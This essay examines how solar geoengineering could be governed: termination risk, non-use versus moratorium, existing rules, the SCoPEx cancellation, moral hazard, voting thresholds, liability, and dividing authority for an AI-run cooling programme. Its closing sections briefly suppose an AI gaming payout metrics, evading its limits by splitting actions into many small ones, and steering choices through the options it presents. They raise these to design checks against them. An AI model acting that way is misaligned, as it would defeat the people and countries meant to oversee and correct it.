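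The longer a programme must run, the more likely it is to be interrupted. If it has a 0.5% chance each year of failing permanently, the chance of failure is 22% over 50 years and 63% over 200. To stay below the 15% limit in Goes, Tuana and Keller's comparison for even 50 years, the yearly chance could be no more than about 0.3%.

Nobody has run a solar geoengineering programme long enough to measure that chance, but malaria programmes provide a rough comparison because they also suppress a danger that can return when the work stops. *Malaria resurgence* (Cohen and colleagues, 2012) reviewed 75 resurgences since the 1930s and linked 68 of them at least partly to weaker control programmes, often because money had run out. Governments would have stronger reasons to keep a planetary cooling programme going, and Parker and Irvine are probably right that they would restart it after an attack. The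 malaria record suggests that designers should worry at least as much about gradual neglect as about attacks. For example, nobody might maintain the spare aircraft because the temperature has been stable for decades.

If an AI runs the injections, switching it off is another way the cooling could stop. Kravitz and colleagues' controller needs only a few equations and one decision a year, so people could keep a copy and run it themselves. Unless they have practised doing so, they may be afraid to switch the AI off.

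## Deciding who may approve a plan and who can stop it

Somebody has to decide whether a planetary AI may start, and somebody needs the authority to switch it off. Governments haven't faced these questions for an AI, but they have argued for years about who may cool the planet, which nobody has yet done on a scale that matters. The Carnegie Endowment, a think tank, quotes the lawyers Edward Parson and Jesse Reynolds, who consider the strongest concerns about solar geoengineering "not geophysical or technical in character, but social and political", such as who would control it and for what purpose.

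### Four positions

Biermann and colleagues (2022), in *Solar geoengineering: The case for an international non-use agreement*, want governments to stop funding the technology's development, ban outdoor experiments, refuse patents, never deploy it, and oppose it as a policy option in international bodies. Any amount of cooling would suit some countries better than others, and Biermann and colleagues think no existing institution could choose an amount fairly and keep control of it for generations. They also argue that nobody can fully know the risks in advance, and that the prospect of a cheap fix gives governments and industry an excuse to delay emissions cuts. The Solar Geoengineering Non-Use Agreement campaign says in its statement *Precaution Means Non-Use* that more than 600 academics support non-use.

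The University of Amsterdam's *Precaution means non-use* (2026) describes a newer legal argument by Margaretha Wewerinke-Singh and colleagues. In international law, precaution ordinarily restrains an activity until evidence shows that its risks are acceptable. They argue that only full-scale use could provide that evidence here, and by then people would already be living with the consequences. A small test can't show what happens to the monsoon, as they say, but it can show how a particle reacts with ozone, and a bad result would be a reason to abandon that particle. Warming also has risks that nobody can test safely, so precaution alone doesn't settle which danger to accept.

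Supporters of research with public oversight reply that ignorance wouldn't stop a frightened government from acting. In 2021 the US National Academies proposed spending $100 million to $200 million on research over five years, with public engagement and rules for outdoor tests. Matthias Honegger, who advises the European Commission, told SRM360, a website about the subject, that open discussion is essential for accountable policy processes to decide for or against use. The UN Environment Programme's *Working Paper on Solar Radiation Modification* (2026) is more cautious, concluding that the technology is not a viable response to climate change but accepting limited scientific inquiry under globally coordinated oversight.

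A moratorium forbids deployment until certain conditions are met. The Climate Overshoot Commission, a group of former heads of government and ministers, recommended one in 2023 while also supporting research. Geoengineering News (2026) reports in *Monthly Solar Geoengineering Updates (April'2026)* that the Council of the European Union called for a moratorium in April 2026, which also did not extend to research. Unlike a non-use agreement, a moratorium can end, so the conditions matter a great deal, but supporters often leave them vague.

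Few researchers openly call for early deployment. Graeme Taylor, Peter Wadhams and Tom Goreau are among those who come closest, arguing in a 2026 preprint that emissions cuts and carbon removal are too slow and that the world may also need governed cooling. The best argument for starting early is that waiting could lead to many deaths, as Harding and colleagues' central estimate suggests. Other researchers have proposed an emergency route, modelled on public health, for temporary use in a severe crisis. But a temporary programme is hard to end once it masks a lot of warming. The Royal Society's *Solar radiation modification* also says the benefits depend on informed and globally coordinated use, which a government acting alone in an emergency couldn't provide.

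### The rules that exist

| Rule | What it covers | Legal force |
|---|---|---|
| Environmental Modification Convention, 1977 | military or other hostile use | binds its parties |
| Biodiversity convention, 2010 decision | geoengineering that may affect biodiversity, except small controlled studies | guidance |
| London Protocol amendment, 2013 | adding material to the sea, so far only to fertilise it | not in force as of 2025 |
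| Tennessee law, 2024, and Florida law, 2025 | releasing substances into the air to change weather, temperature or sunlight | binding within the state |

The Convention on Biological Diversity's 2010 decision comes closest to a worldwide rule. It asks countries to allow no geoengineering that may affect biodiversity until there is an adequate scientific basis and they have properly considered the risks. *CBD reinforces geoengineering moratorium* (2024), by the campaign group ETC Group, reports that countries reaffirmed the decision by consensus in 2024 and urged one another to implement it. Campaigners call the decision a moratorium, but it is guidance according to the convention's own documents. The United States has never joined the convention.

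When countries met again in Yerevan in October 2026, they spent much of their time on money for nature and approved all the major texts, according to Carbon Brief's *COP17* (2026). A decision at such a meeting can't make guidance legally binding, because countries would first have to ratify an amendment or a new protocol, which can be slow. For example, two-thirds of the London Protocol's more than 50 parties must accept its 2013 amendment, and only about six had done so by 2025.

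Switzerland asked the UN Environment Assembly to examine solar geoengineering in 2019 and 2024, and failed both times. McLaren (2024), in *Countries failed to agree first steps on solar geoengineering at the UN*, calls the second proposal, which was for a group of experts, the meeting's most controversial. African countries preferred a public collection of information and wanted the text to mention their ministers' call for a "global governance mechanism for non-use". The United States, with support from Saudi Arabia, considered the resolution premature. Countries had not agreed when Switzerland withdrew the proposal. According to DSG, a non-profit group that promotes public deliberation on solar geoengineering, the next Assembly, in December 2025, had no formal resolution on the subject.

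National rules are patchy. Mexico announced a ban on experiments in January 2023, after the US start-up Make Sunsets had released balloons there without permission. Florida made violating its ban a felony with a fine of up to $100,000. Some supporters of the state laws believe that aircraft already spray the public with chemicals in secret, so the laws are poor evidence of what people think about solar geoengineering itself. The laws also offer little protection, because a haze released elsewhere would still spread over Florida.

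### Late 2026

In October 2026 more than 250 people met in Reykjavik for three days to discuss deliberate intervention in the climate. Heatmap News' *Geoengineering’s Closed-Door Coming-Out Party in Iceland* (2026) describes a field that is more willing to appear in public but deeply divided over money, governance and deployment. A month later, the COP31 climate talks ended without agreement on their main decision. Supporters of cooling can cite that failure as proof that emissions cuts won't come in time, while opponents can cite it as a reason not to trust governments to manage the Earth's temperature together.

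Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) funds some of the most ambitious public research on geoengineering. In May 2025 it announced about £57 million for 21 projects, five of which included plans for small outdoor experiments, such as thickening Arctic sea ice or brightening clouds with sea spray. ARIA requires an environmental assessment and local consultation before each experiment. In May 2026 it opened another call for early-stage climate projects, including exploratory ideas on solar geoengineering, with grants of up to £500,000. *Monthly Solar Geoengineering Updates (May'2026)* (Geoengineering News, 2026) also describes a public dialogue in which 52 people from across Britain discussed the subject for more than 17 hours. They supported further research, especially computer modelling, but had clear concerns about deployment.

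Young (2026) reports in *Stardust has raised $75m to develop sunlight-reflecting particles* that Stardust, a US-Israeli company, has raised $75 million and wants governments as customers. In 2026 it published its own code of conduct and then the design of its particles, which are mostly silica, half a micron wide, and meant for release at an altitude of about 18 kilometres. Its critics object to a private company writing its own rules. A firm that needs governments to buy cooling also has a stake in whether cooling is judged wise, much as the refrigerant plants had a stake in their own baselines. Kloosterman (2026) reports in *What happened to Make Sunsets?* that Make Sunsets, a much smaller business that sells "cooling credits", has 13 months of cash left.

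### A balloon that never flew

The Stratospheric Controlled Perturbation Experiment (SCoPEx) was a Harvard project to release up to about two kilograms of calcium carbonate, the main ingredient of chalk, from a balloon 20 kilometres up and measure how the particles behaved. The physical risk was tiny. The first flight, planned for June 2021 from Kiruna in northern Sweden, would only have tested the equipment, without releasing any particles.

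In February 2021 the Saami Council, which represents the Indigenous people of the region, and three Swedish environmental groups asked for the flight to be cancelled. They complained that the project had arranged a launch without talking to the Swedish government, Swedish researchers or the Saami, and that the committee overseeing it had no member from Sweden. They also saw the flight as a step towards a technology that could weaken emissions cuts, and wanted a body representing the whole world to decide whether anyone should develop it. The committee advised Harvard to wait until it had consulted people in Sweden. The flight never took place, and Harvard ended the project in 2024.

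No estimate of the harm from two kilograms of chalk could have resolved those objections. Similarly, in 2024 the city council of Alameda, California, stopped a test that sprayed sea salt from an old aircraft carrier, although the city's consultants had found no measurable health risk. Hernandez-Galindo and colleagues reviewed past field experiments and attributed many of the cancellations to gaps in governance, public opposition, ethical concerns and a lack of transparency, according to a summary in Geoengineering News.

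Local consent also leaves out many of the people a technology would affect. People near Kiruna would have faced almost no risk from the test, while those with the most to gain or lose from the technology live mainly in hotter countries and had no say either. AI Impacts' *Resisted Technological Temptation* (2023) concludes that small groups of advocates can block individual projects, and that blocking research can block deployment, since large countries seem unwilling to use a method that nobody has tested outdoors. Blocking the technology is a success only if it would have done more harm than good, which the cancelled experiments were meant to help determine.

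### Does a technical fix weaken emissions cuts?

Economists call this worry moral hazard, meaning that people take less care when something else protects them from the consequences. It was the African countries' main concern in 2024, according to DSG's *A Controversial SRM Resolution Was Withdrawn at UNEA-6*.

Experiments with ordinary people have found little evidence that learning about geoengineering weakens support for cutting emissions. Merk, Pönitzsch and Rehdanz (2016) told some participants in Germany about cooling the planet with stratospheric aerosols, then gave all participants the chance to buy carbon offsets. Those who had been told about the technology bought more than those who had not. Cherry, Kallbekken and colleagues (2021) found that Americans who learned about it were no less likely to support a carbon tax.

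Andrews, Delton and Kline (2022) asked groups to play a game in which they had to prevent a climate disaster. One player, the policymaker, could use geoengineering, and the others, the citizens, decided how much to contribute to emissions cuts. Citizens kept contributing when the policymaker used geoengineering. But policymakers expected them to stop, so they avoided geoengineering even when it would have left everyone better off.

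The people in these studies don't set energy policy, and there is hardly any direct evidence about those who do. Newt Gingrich, a former speaker of the US House of Representatives, promoted geoengineering in 2008 as a way to deal with warming without penalising ordinary Americans. An oil company has more to gain from that argument than a student in a laboratory game does.

Economic models differ on whether cooling the planet would weaken efforts to cut emissions. In a 2026 preprint by Bjordal, van Dijk and colleagues, cooling raises incomes, especially in poor countries, but may also encourage higher emissions. In several of the models Clark reviewed, emissions cuts slow down. Millard-Ball (2012) showed that the opposite could happen if a desperate country credibly threatens to start cooling by itself, because other countries may cut their emissions to avoid the side effects. AI Impacts doubts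 that any such reasoning predicts much, because countries' present climate efforts don't look like the choices of a rational actor.

An AI planner with only a temperature target would behave more like the models than like the public, so the reassuring experiments don't apply to it. Its designers could give it a separate emissions target that cooling can't help it meet. A WHO-funded report from Argentina recommends a similar "non-substitution" safeguard for governments, according to Geoengineering News.

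### Whose consent, and whose temperature?

If every country has to agree, any one of them can block the plan. Pacaol and Tumulak (2026), in *Earned Consent*, argue that the right to refuse may not be absolute and that others could override a major emitter's refusal. This would prevent rich polluters from denying help to poor, hot countries. It is less useful when the polluters want the cooling and poorer countries refuse. Somebody would also still have to judge which countries had lost the right to refuse.

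Consultation protects people less than consent does, because an AI's operators can consult a village about a plantation and then go ahead with it even if the village objects. Wewerinke-Singh and colleagues call it a misconception that taking part in the governance of research can replace the power to decide.

Countries may want different amounts of cooling. Because cooling is cheap, the country that wants the most can provide it, and all the others get that amount too. Weitzman (2015) called this the free-driver problem. Suppose five countries would prefer 0, 0.2, 0.5, 0.8 and 1.5°C of cooling. If each may act alone, the world gets 1.5°C. If each increase needs a simple majority vote, the world gets 0.5°C.

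Weitzman's remedy is to require a larger majority when too much cooling is worse than too little. If every tenth of a degree too much does three times as much harm as a tenth too little, the right threshold is three-quarters. Four of the five countries would vote to go from 0 to 0.2°C, but only three would vote to go further, so cooling would stop at 0.2°C, which is also the level with the least total harm in this invented example. The rule assumes that countries accept the result of the vote. It also assumes that a given error hurts every country equally, which is plainly false.

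A single country may find it harder to impose its choice than the free-driver argument implies. Salata Institute's *Who could afford to geoengineer the planet?* (2026) reports a finding that rogue players are unlikely to take control of the Earth's temperature. Smith, Alberola and colleagues found that other countries would probably detect any programme large enough to affect the climate, because satellites could spot the plumes and the special aircraft would be hard to hide. But rivalry between large powers remains possible. Lazard's *Planetary Power* (2026) argues that states and companies increasingly pursue these technologies for strategic advantage while governance lags behind.

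An AI with a fixed temperature target would make this dispute easy to overlook, because "keep warming below 1.5°C" sounds technical even though it determines how much cooling each of the five countries gets. The AI should have to report the result for each region, including those that would have preferred a different target.

### Who pays when something goes wrong

Suppose severe droughts used to hit a region once every 20 years, and after cooling begins they come once every 15 years. The yearly chance has risen from 5% to 6.7%, so about a quarter of the droughts are due to the programme. Nobody can tell which ones, so a farmer who has to prove that the programme caused this year's drought will probably lose in court.

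Horton and Keith (2019) suggest insurance that pays out automatically when rainfall drops below an agreed level, whatever the cause. Countries that believe cooling is safe should be willing to fund the insurance, since they expect to pay little extra. Claimants wouldn't need to prove anything, but the scheme would cover only the harms somebody thought to insure. If an AI ran the cooling programme, people outside the programme would need to own the rain gauges, because an AI scored on low payouts would gain from readings that were too high.

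Stardust proposes particles with a built-in signature, so that inspectors can trace them to their source. Kushnir (2026) argues in *Decision-Making on Sunlight Reflection Technology Needs Measurement* that any decision about the technology would need such tools. Kushnir co-wrote one of Stardust's papers, but the point is reasonable. However, a signature couldn't show whether the particles had caused a drought.

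### Who can stop it

A country that objects to cooling might try to undo it. In simulations by Jones, Haywood and colleagues, injections of coarse calcite removed some of the haze and offset about 30% of the cooling. One group of countries might spend money cooling the planet while another spends money reversing it, so a legal way to stop a programme would be much better.

Suddenly halting a large programme is dangerous, so the right to halt should mean a right to freeze the programme at its present size and then phase it out. If every increase needs the support of three-quarters of the countries, just over a quarter can impose the freeze. If permission also expires every five years, supporters have to win the vote again, and losing it would start a slow phase-out. Without an expiry date, opponents would have to assemble a majority against a programme that already had staff, contracts and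 an income.

### What an AI may propose and what it may carry out

AI Impacts compares geoengineering with building advanced AI and finds that in both cases a single actor could affect the whole world while governance is unclear or missing. An AI that ran a planetary programme would combine the two problems. The obvious precaution is to let the AI propose any action but carry out very few, which is in line with Amodei and colleagues' view of purely advisory systems.

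The SCoPEx objectors would probably answer that a proposal can do harm before anyone acts on it. An AI that announced a $12.5 billion solution to warming might weaken a government's will to spend hundreds of billions on clean power, even if nobody built the aircraft. The AI would also influence the decision by choosing which options to show. If all three plans it offers include a large plantation, people can approve or reject each one without seeing a plan without one.

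Its designers could divide the authority like this:

| Action | Who decides |
|---|---|
| Calculate and publish plans | the AI, provided it shows regional effects and includes a plan without the disputed method |
| Run a small outdoor test | a body independent of the project, with members from the place concerned |
| Start or expand a programme that affects other countries | a large majority of the affected countries, for a fixed period |
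| Run the programme from day to day within its limits | the AI, with people trained to take over |
| Freeze the programme | a minority of the affected countries |

The limits on the AI's authority have to apply to the total of its actions. Otherwise it could stay within them by dividing a programme into a thousand small tests, or by buying 400 million hectares one farm at a time. The people who vote also need forecasts from somebody other than the AI, or they will be approving its plan based only on its own description.

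The hardest part is that the body in the third row doesn't exist. The UN Environment Assembly couldn't agree even to appoint a group of experts, so an AI that had to wait for the affected countries' approval might wait for decades. If its plan would save hundreds of thousands of lives a year, its owners would feel strong pressure to let it begin without permission, and many people would support them. Governments could resist this much more easily if they had set up the body before anyone built the AI.
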